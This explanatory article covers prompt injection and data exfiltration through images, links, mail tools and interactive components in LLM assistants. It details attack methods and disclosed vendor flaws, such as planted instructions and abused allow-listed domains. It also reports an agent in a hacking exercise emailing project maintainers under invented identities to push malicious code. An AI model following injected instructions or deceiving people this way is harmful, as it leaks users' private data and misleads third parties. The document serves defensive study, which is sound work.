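# Security risks from tools and interactive output in language models: phishing text, links and other interface elements

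## What tools and rendered output add to a language model

A large language model is a program that reads text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini place a model inside a larger application, the host, which runs the model, displays its output and carries out its tool calls. A tool is a function the model can call to act outside the conversation, for instance to search the web, send mail or open a page. Hosts also turn some of the model's text into rendered output, such as an image, a link, a form or a button.

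Tools and rendered output make an assistant more useful, but they also give attackers new opportunities. An image or link that the host displays can send private data to an outside party without authorisation, which security engineers call data exfiltration. A message or button that the model produces can also trick whoever sees it into giving up a password or money. In February 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began labelling certain capabilities of its products "Elevated Risk" because, it said, the web and connected apps change the security risks.

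### From request to display

An assistant that summarises mail is enough to show where the new risks arise. Suppose a user asks it for a summary of the day's messages.

The host adds this request to the model's context, the text that the model reads before it writes. The context already holds instructions from the developer who built the assistant. A text-only model starts the same way, but the only further input it receives is what the user types next. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes early AI systems this way, as conversations between a single user and a single agent.

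Next the model calls a tool by writing structured text that names a function for fetching mail and gives a date. The host recognises the format and fetches the messages with the user's own access rights. If a text-only model wrote the same characters, nothing would happen. Even in a modern assistant, the model never accesses the mailbox itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 notes that Claude "outputs text only". Because the host carries out the action, a designer can set a limit there that holds whatever the model writes.

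The host then copies the fetched messages into the context. One comes from a colleague, one from a bank, one from a stranger. Anyone who knows the user's address can now put text in front of the model, and the user may not have read that text. With a text-only model a user could paste in an email, but the user would choose which one. The exposure goes beyond mail. Calendar invites and shared documents reach an assistant in the same way, and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls every web page an agent visits "a potential vector for attack". (An agent is a model that works through a task over many tool calls, often without consulting the user in between.)

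The model then writes its output, which can draw on both the private messages and the stranger's text in its context. The output may be the summary or another tool call. If it is a tool call, the host acts again and the cycle repeats, whereas a text-only model can only end its turn with text on a screen.

Finally, the host renders the answer. It displays link notation as a clickable link, and if the answer contains image notation, the host or the user's browser fetches the image from the internet. Rendering can therefore turn the model's text into a network request, whereas a text-only system would just print the characters.

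### How a web address carries data

A web address can include text after the site's name, and the site receives all of it when someone opens the link. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links* gives a harmless example. A user asks where to find cars for sale nearby, and ChatGPT, which has information that the user lives in London, offers a link to a car-search site with "London" at the end of the address. The added word makes the link useful, but opening the link also reveals to the site where the user lives.

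A web address could also hold information other than a city name, such as an email address or the title of a confidential document, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. Websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, so an attacker who runs the site only has to read the log. The attacker needs no access to the user's device, and the page that opens can look ordinary.

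In a one-click attack, the data leaves when the user clicks a link. An image can send the data without a click, because the browser has to request the image from its server before showing it, and the request contains the image's full address. If that address includes a line from the user's mail, the server receives the line before the user sees anything. This is called a zero-click attack because the user does not have to touch the harmful element, though the user in this example did ask for a summary.

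Link previews, like images, trigger an outgoing request, because the host fetches the page to show its title. *Silent Egress* (2026) found that in a local test system, automatic previews let an attacker cause an unintended outgoing request about 89% of the time while the visible answer stayed benign. Someone who checks only the wording of the assistant's answers would miss such a leak.

### Prompt injection

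An assistant that puts a user's mail into an image address has usually been steered by prompt injection, which is text in outside content, such as a web page or an email, that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. In Anthropic's example, an attacker sends an email with hidden text instructing the agent to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack succeeds, forwards the messages. The attacker does not need to pick a victim, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

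The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and borrows from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types part of a command into a form field, such as a name field, and the database runs it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is misleading. Because a database engine handles commands and data differently, programmers could fix SQL injection by sending the two separately, so that the engine never treats what a visitor types as a command. A language model receives both as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. If a recruiter's system gives a model the instruction to score a CV and then the CV itself, a sentence in the CV that calls for approval arrives in the same form as the recruiter's instruction.

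Developers wrap each part of the context in tags that state its role, such as system, user or tool, but these tags do not reliably separate instructions from data. Research suggests that one reason is the embedding, the list of numbers by which a model represents a token at its first layer. An ordinary model gives a word the same embedding whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the embeddings of data so that the two differ from the first layer on. Models with this change separated instructions from data better, even without dedicated safety training. The method changes the model's architecture, so it cannot be turned on as a setting in an existing assistant.

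The other line of work looks at how a model uses the tags it has. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured which role a model internally assigns to a piece of text. In normal conversations, text with a user tag also tends to sound like a user, which makes the effects of tag and style hard to separate. They therefore wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained probes (small classifiers that read the model's internal state) to tell the tags apart. Because the passages were the same, the probes could only pick up the role. When they applied the probes to text whose style and tag disagreed, the model's internal role for the text followed the style. Injected text therefore took on the role it imitated, along with that role's privileges.

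David C concludes that a model is an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party induces to use its privileges on that party's behalf. On this view, filters and training reduce the risk of an attack but don't eliminate it, so designers should assume that, at worst, an attacker could use the assistant's tools as if given direct access to them.

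Defenses against prompt injection have improved, but some risk remains. Willison (2026), a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, reports on a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an assistant and extract a secret from it. About 6,000 attempts failed. The assistant used Claude Opus 4.6 with a short list of rules against acting on the content of emails. Willison was impressed but still would not deploy such a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because earlier failures do not guarantee that a more skilled attacker would fail.

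*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%. A later benchmark uses attacks that contestants devised and that worked across many models. Anthropic reports that these attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 1.0% of the time with fifteen. For the strongest model from another developer, the success rate with fifteen attempts was 9.2%.

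The risk also depends on how an attack reaches the model. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), one version of GPT-5.6 failed on about 0.05% of attacks that came directly through the chat, but on 3.77% of those that came through content the agent processed. The gap is a rough measure of the added risk from the third step in the mail example, when strangers' text enters the context, but the two tests used different attacks, so the ratio is not exact.

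A failure rate of 0.1%, which would be excellent for most software, still matters here because the attacker chooses the inputs and email costs almost nothing to send. OpenAI wrote in a December 2025 post, quoted by Fortune (2025), that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

Early prompt injections were blunt commands. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective ones now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible pretexts, and that filters usually miss them. To catch a message that reads like routine office business, a filter would have to detect a lie, often without the context needed to do so.

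### Forms of output, in order of power

The harm a steered model can do depends on what its host turns its text into. The forms below run from weakest to strongest, but the order is rough because a single sent message can do more harm than a hundred leaked images.

When the host displays a model's output as plain text, a web address in it does nothing until somebody copies it into a browser. The text can still mislead. For example, a summary that presents a stranger's demand for payment as a routine invoice may cost the reader money even if it contains no link.

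Most chat hosts render markdown, a notation that uses a few symbols to mark headings, bold type and links. A link has a label and an address, and the reader normally sees only the label. A click can therefore send out data contained in the address or take the reader to a page that an attacker controls. Readers are also more likely to trust a link in the assistant's answer than one in a stranger's email.

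**Images can load without a click.** The request for an image can carry out a short piece of text, such as a password-reset code or a client's name, and it brings back a picture. Some hosts close this channel entirely. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) states that Gemini does not render images from external addresses.

A language model with a mail-sending tool can send text, including whole documents, outside the conversation to people who never chose to deal with a language model. The messages come from the user's real account, so the usual advice to check the sender's address does not help the recipients. An assistant is compromised when somebody other than its user or operator is steering its output or actions. A compromised assistant with a mail-sending tool can both leak data and carry out phishing, which is the sending of deceptive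 messages to obtain a click, a password or money.

**Interactive components** are small working applications, with forms, filters and buttons, that the host displays inside the conversation. *Software as Content* (Xie and Xie, 2026) argues that chat is a poor medium for structured tasks and proposes generated applications as the main channel between people and agents. In its design, each button press triggers the agent directly, and users need not even know that an agent is there. This is convenient but risky, because a person who presses a button may have little idea what it will make the agent do. Unlike links, images and messages, which leak what the assistant already holds, a form can collect information that only the user knows.

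With A2UI, a format from Google, the agent sends a description of the interface and the host application draws it with its own components, which avoids passing executable code across a trust boundary. MCP Apps, a standard from Anthropic and OpenAI, instead lets a tool supply its own web-page interface for the host to display.

### Three adversaries

The attacker behind a harmful message or leak can be any of three quite different people, and a defence against one may not stop another.

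A user with an account may ask the assistant for material to scam other people, either openly or under a pretext. For example, a user might ask the mail assistant to write and send a false invoice to every contact. The assistant is then doing what its user wants, so an approval dialog, which asks a person to permit an action, does not help because the scammer will approve. The remaining defenses are refusal by the model and detection by the company that runs it. Anthropic tests this risk separately from prompt injection. In its September 2026 tests, run without the finished product's safeguards, the model refused about 86% of the time on 112 malicious computer-use tasks, which included surveillance and the distribution of harmful content.

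An attacker who plants content in an email or web page has no account with the assistant and no other contact with it. The victim is the user. Refusal training helps less here because the planted request may look like a normal task, such as asking a mail assistant to forward a message. But the user wants to stop the attack, so a warning or confirmation step can work if the user reads it. Security engineers analyse such attacks by their source, where the attacker can influence the system, and their sink, the capability that then does harm.

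The maker of a malicious tool or component starts from a stronger position, because the user or the operator has given the product access. If the mail assistant has a translation add-on, for example, the add-on's maker normally receives every message sent for translation. The maker also writes the text that returns to the context and, where the host allows it, the form that appears on the screen. None of this requires the model to mistake data for an instruction. Willison describes a similar distinction in a case from August 2026, when the researcher Johann Rehberger got a coding agent to run hostile code. A reader objected that this was not prompt injection in the classic sense, since the agent never followed a planted instruction, and Willison agreed. Better separation of instructions from data would not have prevented the attack.

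An agent can also send deceptive messages when no hostile person is involved. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute ran hacking exercises in which agents had live internet access and the developers' safeguards against hacking were off. Willison recounts that an agent running Claude Mythos 5 emailed the maintainers of a real open-source project under invented identities, trying unsuccessfully to get them to accept malicious code. The agent apparently took the project for part of the exercise.

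## Analyses of where the danger arises

OpenAI analyses attacks on ChatGPT using two terms from traditional security engineering, "source" and "sink". In the mail assistant, a stranger's email is a source, and the image request that carries a password-reset code to the stranger's server is a sink. OpenAI argues that an attacker needs both, so a designer can stop an attack at either end. Because filters at the source miss the most effective attacks, OpenAI puts much of its effort into sinks. Its Safe Url check, for instance, looks for information from the conversation that is about to be sent out.

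### Sources, sinks and the capped refund

Whether a capability is a sink depends partly on who can see its effects. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page on an optional setting that restricts ChatGPT's outside connections, advises administrators to let an app write data only if they are confident that nobody untrusted will see the result. By that standard, adding a note to a private calendar is fairly safe, but adding it to one shared with outsiders could leak data.

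Sorting sources into trusted and untrusted is less reliable than it looks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which classifies prompt injections along nine dimensions, describes a system that trusts internal email and distrusts external email. An attacker who gets into a colleague's mailbox can evade restrictions that apply only to outsiders. Blocking all external email would not work either, because the assistant often needs it for its task. An attacker may also split an injection across several inputs that the agent later combines, so checking each input separately might not detect it.

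David C relays a simple rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger has no right to send mail from the user's account, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's email should lose that right too. This is a serious limitation, because answering strangers is one of the things people want a mail assistant for.

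OpenAI compares an agent to a human customer service worker who can grant refunds. Some customers lie to the worker or make threats. The employer writes rules but expects the worker to be fooled sometimes, so a separate system flags likely phishing emails and limits how much the worker can refund, which caps the loss even when a lie succeeds. OpenAI recommends that developers ask what controls a human in the agent's position would have, and build those. It expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would, but adds that using one is not always feasible or cost-effective.

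The comparison works well for refunds, with two reservations. First, a company's human workers do not all fall for the same story, whereas copies of a model share their weaknesses. With a limit of $50 per conversation, an attacker could still take $50,000 over a thousand conversations, so the company also needs a limit on the total. Second, secrets cannot be divided up the way money can. A password-reset code is only a few characters long, so any limit on outgoing text that allows a useful message also allows the code.

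### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a more specific test for data theft, which users can apply to their own tools. It warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker may be able to direct the model through prompt injection in the untrusted content, making it read private data and send it to them. Willison concludes that an attacker can easily steal data from a system with all three, and that removing any one prevents this kind of theft.

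Removing either the data or the means of sending it prevents theft almost by definition, because nobody can steal data that the system does not hold or cannot send. The claim that theft is easy is less certain, because it describes the models of 2025 and is now dated. In August 2026 Willison discussed tests that Anthropic had commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts, spread over 72 scenarios, succeeded against three Claude models in Anthropic's coding agent with an automatic safeguard (auto mode) switched on. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that the safeguard could catch a hostile software package that an agent had installed for what seemed a good reason.

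Willison considers the outgoing channel the easiest of the three to remove. Private data is often the reason for connecting a tool. Untrusted content is difficult to keep out because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model, as Willison observed when a software maker advised its customers to keep it out. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode cuts the outgoing channel. Browsing, for example, uses stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The restriction does not depend on a model's judgement, so text that deceives the model cannot lift it.

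OpenAI does not guarantee that Lockdown Mode will stop all data from getting out, because apps that remain enabled, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques may still offer a route. The hard part of applying the trifecta is knowing whether an outgoing channel is closed. Willison counts even a link that the user might click as one.

The three conditions can also come together without anyone planning it. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a standard that lets users connect tools from different makers to one assistant. Someone may add a tool that reads private files and later another that fetches web pages, and neither maker can see the combination. Sometimes a single tool meets all three conditions. Willison cites the MCP server for GitHub, a code-sharing site. The server could read reports that anyone could file, access private projects and publish proposed changes.

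### When the reader is the one who acts

Suppose the mail assistant can only read messages, and its host shows only plain text. A stranger writes that a supplier has changed banks. The assistant's summary repeats this as fact, and the user logs in to the bank and pays the wrong account. The software has no outgoing channel, so one condition of the trifecta is missing and no private data leaves the system. The money is still lost, because the user carries out the harmful action, and does so where the host cannot detect it.

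Lockdown Mode has the same gap. OpenAI acknowledges that hidden instructions in an uploaded file could still lead ChatGPT to give an incorrect answer.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, concedes that the trifecta covers only data exfiltration and welcomes a broader rule from Meta, the *Agents Rule of Two*. It allows an agent at most two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. "Change state" covers actions such as deleting a file or placing an order. In a comment soon afterward, under the username simonw, Willison noted that the rule treats the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the power to change state as safe, although it can do harm even when the agent has no private data.

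The wider rule does not prevent the attack with false bank details either. The assistant in that example complies because it has only two of the three properties: it reads untrusted mail and has access to private mail, but the change of state takes place at the bank. When a task requires all three, Meta's rule calls for supervision, for instance by a person who approves the agent's actions. Supervision can work well against theft, but deceptive text targets the person supervising.

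*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes this other route to harm as a two-stage deception. The attacker first misleads the agent by corrupting its data, tools or memory, and the agent then misleads its user. In one example, a hidden note in a résumé steers an assistant that screens job applicants, and the assistant's advice then influences the hiring manager. The harm is a bad decision that the manager believes is their own, rather than a theft.

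Li and colleagues contrast this with phishing. A phishing email reaches its target directly, and people have learned to be wary of unsolicited mail. A person who has handed a task to an agent asks "Is this done?" rather than "Is this safe?" The agent's messages also come from inside the user's defences. Automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's output too little, adds to the danger. Li and colleagues tested the idea in an experiment with 303 people.

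The contrast with phishing may be slightly overstated. An email from a colleague's hijacked account also comes from someone the reader trusts, and security staff have dealt with those for years. The account is useful because it separates the chance that an attacker misleads the model from the chance that the user then acts on the result. If these were 2% and 50%, for example, 1% of attempts would do harm. A designer can reduce either chance, but a better model reduces only the first and may increase the second, since people have good reason to check a reliable assistant less often.

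The first stage does not require a planted instruction. If the stranger's email states the false bank details and the assistant summarises it accurately, the model has followed only its user's instructions. Training a model to ignore instructions in data would not help in this case, but a summary that makes clear who is making the claim would.

### Repeated attempts

A low success rate for a single attempt can understate the risk, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 63%. In general, the probability of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the probability that a single attempt succeeds.

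Cutting the success rate per attempt to 0.1% lowers the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to 63%. An attacker facing a defence that is ten times better therefore needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success.

Real attempts are not independent, and the table shows how far test results differ from what the formula predicts using the average success rate per attempt. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures from November 2025 for one, ten and 100 attempts. Anthropic's July 2026 tests of Claude Opus 5 in coding tasks gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, with and without probes that inspect incoming content for injected instructions.

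| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5, no probes (Anthropic) | 0.56% | 200 per scenario | 27 of 40 scenarios | 13 of 40 |
| Opus 5, with probes (Anthropic) | 0.18% | 200 per scenario | 12 of 40 scenarios | 4 of 40 |

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, but by less than the formula predicts, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. In the extreme case, an average success rate of 1% could come from 100 scenarios, with the attack always working in one and never in the other 99. An attacker who tried 100 times against a random scenario would then still have only a 1% chance of success. The formula tends to overstate the risk to any one target and is best read as a warning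 about what an average can hide.

Whether attempts succeed independently matters little to an attacker who does not care which users are compromised. Sending one email to each of 1,000 users, with an average success rate of 1%, compromises ten assistants on average, whether or not the outcomes are linked. Linked outcomes make the total vary more, so the same email sent to all the users may compromise hundreds of assistants or none.

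Anthropic adds that its tests deliberately favor the attacker. Real attackers usually do not know how their target is set up, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls because attackers will probably need to refine their method. For example, if each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a separate 10% chance of getting the attacker caught and blocked, the attacker succeeds before being caught only about 9% of the time. But this only helps if someone is watching, and an attacker who sends one email to each of many unconnected people leaves little pattern for anyone to notice.

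### Blocking attacks or capping the damage

*How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"* responds to an article in *The Economist* that urged AI developers to think like Victorian engineers, who built bridges stronger than necessary because they could not trust their iron. Willison objects that 99% protection is "a failing grade" in application security, because an attacker will look for the 1% that gets through. The engineers' safety margins were meant for unreliable materials, not for someone searching for weaknesses.

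Willison (2025) also rejects the common reply that no security fix is perfect. SQL injection has a complete fix, and programmers who apply it incorrectly can correct the mistake and be fully protected again. Tests of published defences support his distrust of lower standards. He recounts that 14 researchers tested 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks, letting attackers adapt to each defence. The attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally shown attack success rates near zero.

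David C's argument implies that language models have no equivalent of the fix for SQL injection. He therefore advises designers to limit the impact of attacks as well as their likelihood, and to consider doing without a language model where the remaining risk is too high. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, argues that prevention is impossible in general but that models are getting much better at blocking specific cases. If so, requiring the model itself to block every attack amounts to refusing to use it.

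Willison does not quite insist on that. Removing the outgoing channel is itself a cap, since it limits the data an attacker can receive through the software to zero. He has also recommended giving coding agents only credentials with strict spending limits, to reduce the damage from theft. He responded to the 720 failed attacks by looking harder for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%, and at that rate there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds.

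So the reply from OpenAI and David C is the stronger position, provided the cap is tight enough for the loss in question. A refund limit is enough for refunds because a company can absorb a few fraudulent ones. With medical records or a client list, one successful attack may expose everything, so Willison is right to demand that the channel be closed completely. For the false bank details, the effective cap is a daily transfer limit or a second signature on large payments, both set outside the assistant.

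The expected loss from deceptive text is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance of misleading the model, times the chance that the user complies, times the damage from each success. Analysing a system's design can bound the damage, and tests can estimate the chance of misleading the model, although TechRepublic notes of OpenAI's figures that a success rate in a test environment is not the probability of a real breach. The number of attempts and the rate of compliance depend on how attackers and users behave, which a diagram of sources and sinks doesn't show. For example, if 50% of users pay a false invoice instead of 5%, the expected loss from the same software is ten times as high.

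## Disclosed flaws in which displayed images and links leaked data

Since 2023, security researchers have repeatedly made commercial assistants leak private data. A researcher typically plants instructions in a web page, file or email, asks the assistant an ordinary question, and checks whether private data reaches a server the researcher controls. Most researchers tell the vendor before publishing, so their reports usually include dates and describe the fix.

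In seven of the eight cases below, data leaked when a program loaded an image. In the eighth, Claude's web fetch tool, which opens pages for the model, leaked data by following links. Johann Rehberger documented the first four cases on the blog Embrace The Red. The security company Noma found the Agentforce flaw, the security company PromptArmor found the next two, and the researcher Ayush Paul found the last.

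| Product | Element | What could leak | Vendor's fix | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | Image | Text on the open web page, and the conversation | Images load only from a few Microsoft sites | Reported April 8, 2023; fix confirmed June 15, 2023 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Image | Earlier messages in the conversation | Images load only after a click | Reported July 12, 2023; closed July 26, 2023 |
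| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Image | Details of the conversation | A check on each image address, at first only in the web app | Reported April 2023; first fix December 2023; further fix about August 2025 |
| GitHub Copilot Chat | Image | Source code that the assistant could see | No images from untrusted sites | Reported February 2024; fixed that year |
| Agentforce (Salesforce) | Image | Customer contacts, sales details, internal communications | No output to untrusted addresses; Salesforce regained a lapsed domain | Reported July 28, 2025; fix September 8; public September 2025 |
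| Superhuman | Image | Full text of several emails and parts of more than 40 | Superhuman disabled the features, then patched them | Reported December 5, 2025; first patch December 9; public January 12, 2026 |
| Copilot Cowork (Microsoft) | Image in a message to the user | Links for downloading the user's files | No fix announced at publication; administrators can block downloads | Public May 2026 |
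| Claude's web fetch tool | Links that the tool opened | The user's name, home city and employer | The tool no longer follows links inside pages it has fetched | Public July 9, 2026; fixed by July 15 |

### Images that load by default

Bing Chat could read the web page that its user had open. As Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* explains, a comment or advertisement on that page could make the assistant leak other text from the page, including any passwords, by displaying an image whose address contained that text. In his demonstration, Rehberger delayed the leak until a couple of turns into the conversation to show that the attacker still had control after the first answer.

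Microsoft's fix included a content security policy, a rule sent with a web page that limits which outside addresses the page may load from or contact. The policy let Bing Chat load images only from a few Microsoft sites, and the browser enforces it regardless of what the model writes.

Anthropic took two weeks to respond to the same flaw in Claude, where an uploaded file could cause the leak. Its fix kept images but made the user click "Show Image" before one loaded, so an attack now needed a click to work. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* calls this imperfect but accepts that it stopped automatic leaks.

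OpenAI took much longer to fix the flaw in ChatGPT. Rehberger reported it in April 2023, when OpenAI had no programme for rewarding such reports, and found little interest there in fixing it. The first fix, released in December, made the web app check with an OpenAI server that an image's address was safe before displaying the image. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reports that the check still let some requests through to an untrusted site, enough to leak small amounts of text, and that the iPhone app had no check at all. OpenAI did not publish the criteria, so outsiders could not tell why one address passed and a nearly identical one failed, whereas anyone can read a content security policy.

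Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called the fix "half-baked" and expected a creative attacker to get around it. Rehberger presented ways around it in 2024. The security company Tenable (2025) independently found gaps and reported them to OpenAI in December 2024, but OpenAI had not deployed a solution when Tenable published its findings. Further measures followed around August 2025, more than two years after the first report. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* (Embrace The Red, 2026) describes the current check, which relies on OpenAI's own index of the web, as a significant improvement, though Rehberger adds that small leaks are still possible.

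After Rehberger reported the flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers, GitHub stopped the assistant from showing images from untrusted sites. This remedy was already well known. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had applied it to Bing Chat eight months before Rehberger's report, and Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat* notes that the two flaws were similar. Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* lists five earlier products with the same weakness, including Google Bard and Amazon Q.

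These first cases arose from code that developers had written to display markdown images in chat windows for text-only models, where it was harmless. The same code became dangerous once assistants gained access to private data and text written by strangers.

### Allow-lists that let data through

The usual remedy is an allow-list, which contains the only addresses or actions a system permits. Several later flaws occurred in products that already had one.

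Salesforce sells software for managing customer records, and its Agentforce product lets businesses build AI agents that work with those records. Many of these businesses have a website form for potential customers. Noma showed that an attacker could write instructions in the form, and the system would store them as ordinary customer data. When an employee later asked Agentforce about the entry, the agent followed the instructions and displayed an image that leaked customer data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 for the flaw.

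Salesforce had a content security policy meant to prevent this, but one of the domains it permitted had expired. Anyone could register the domain cheaply, and Noma's researchers did. An allow-list identifies sites by name, so a domain stays permitted even after someone else acquires it.

According to Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce products, the company acknowledged the report after three days and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents after about six weeks. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* reports that Salesforce also regained the lapsed domain.

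The Agentforce fix restricted web addresses in displayed output, but it did not stop attackers from planting instructions or prevent the agent from sending data by email. In April 2026, Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reported that instructions in a public lead form could make Agentforce send customer records out by email. Salesforce patched this flaw too, and Microsoft patched a similar one in which a form on its SharePoint service could trigger an email containing customer data.

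Superhuman, an email application with an assistant, included a Google domain that hosts documents in its list of permitted domains. The same domain also hosts a forms service, where anyone can create a form and read what is submitted to it. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a user asking for a summary of recent mail while a hostile email was still unopened in the inbox. The assistant's answer contained an image, and loading it submitted the contents of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, to the attacker's form.

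Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on the first working day after the report and deployed a patch the next day. PromptArmor ranks this among the best responses it has seen to an AI vulnerability. In January, PromptArmor reported further problems that required another round of patches.

Two more products allowed connections by default to a site that an attacker could use to collect data. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* records that Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could by default contact only certain domains, including Anthropic's own service for developers. An attacker who steered the agent could make it upload the user's files to the attacker's account on that service. The default list of allowed domains in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, included a public site that logs incoming requests.

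So even a reputable company's site is safe to permit only if it offers no service through which a stranger could receive what the assistant sends. Large domains host many services, and Willison calls finding domains that meet this standard "a tricky proposition".

In June 2025, a researcher at Legit Security found that Copilot Chat could leak secrets and private source code through GitHub's own image delivery service, which the policy on image sources permitted. Nudge Security's *CamoLeak* (2025) notes that the assistant could also suggest malicious packages to the user. GitHub then stopped trying to separate safe images from unsafe ones and, according to Legit Security's *CamoLeak*, turned off images in Copilot Chat completely. Programmers lose little from this, since they seldom need pictures in an answer about code, but the loss would be greater for an assistant that people use to draw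 pictures or compare products.

### New features without the old protection

A company may fix a flaw in one product and still ship it in another. ChatGPT's iPhone and Mac apps lacked the image check after the web app had received it, because each app had to run the check itself. In 2023, Rehberger suggested that OpenAI move the check to its servers, where it would cover every app. In 2026 he still considered incomplete adoption a real risk, because a developer who does not know about a protection will not add it to a new feature.

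Superhuman had the same problem within its own product range. Its newer assistant, Superhuman Go, could read web pages and connect to services such as Gmail and Stripe. PromptArmor found that a hostile page could make it leak financial data from an email through an image on the attacker's own site, without exploiting a permitted domain. Superhuman Go had the weaker protection despite having access to the most data. Superhuman's mail assistant could also open any web address to answer questions, so an attacker could leak data without using an image.

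In April 2026, three months after the Superhuman disclosure, PromptArmor reported nearly the same flaw to OpenAI. An update had extended Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to everyday work such as sorting email. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* shows Codex displaying an image that sent the user's emails to an attacker's form on the same Google service. OpenAI fixed the flaw, but the company that handles its vulnerability reports took more than three weeks to confirm it. By then, OpenAI had been working on image leaks in ChatGPT for more than two years.

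Anthropic designed Claude's web fetch tool to open only web addresses that had already appeared, for instance in the user's message or in search results, and not addresses the model composed. This prevents the ordinary leak, in which an attacker gets the model to write private data into an address and open it. The protection later turned out to have an exception, because the tool also followed links on pages it had already fetched, and an agent's choice of links can carry information.

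Paul built a fake coffee-shop website that exploited the exception. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, reports that the site obtained the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude knew from its memory of earlier conversations. The site showed the hostile text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the page would have seen nothing odd. Anthropic removed the exception but paid no reward, saying its staff had already found the problem.

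*The Read-Only Lie*, a blog post about the case by אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם, argues that Anthropic closed one channel but left the underlying problem, because a tool that can only read pages still sends data out with every request. The point is sound, but channels differ in how much they can leak. Images in Superhuman could carry dozens of emails in one answer, whereas Paul's method spelled out a few short facts over many requests. A channel that slow is unlikely to leak a whole long document, but it can still leak a password-reset code.

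### When a second program makes the request

A host can control its own display and still leak data through another program that shows the assistant's output. Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office work, asks for permission before it sends an email or posts a message in Teams, Microsoft's chat application. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found that the agent sent messages to the user without asking. This exception seems sensible because the messages are addressed only to the user.

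However, the message could contain an image from an outside site. When the user opened it in Teams or Outlook, the program loaded the image and sent out links from which anyone could download the user's files. The Cowork screen did not show the message's contents, so the user could not have spotted the image there.

PromptArmor published this as a risk in the product's design, with each part working as intended. It advised administrators to limit what users can access and described a setting that blocks file downloads. The setting also stops people from printing files or opening them in Word and Excel, so few organisations are likely to apply it to everything. PromptArmor privately reported a separate flaw in Cowork to Microsoft.

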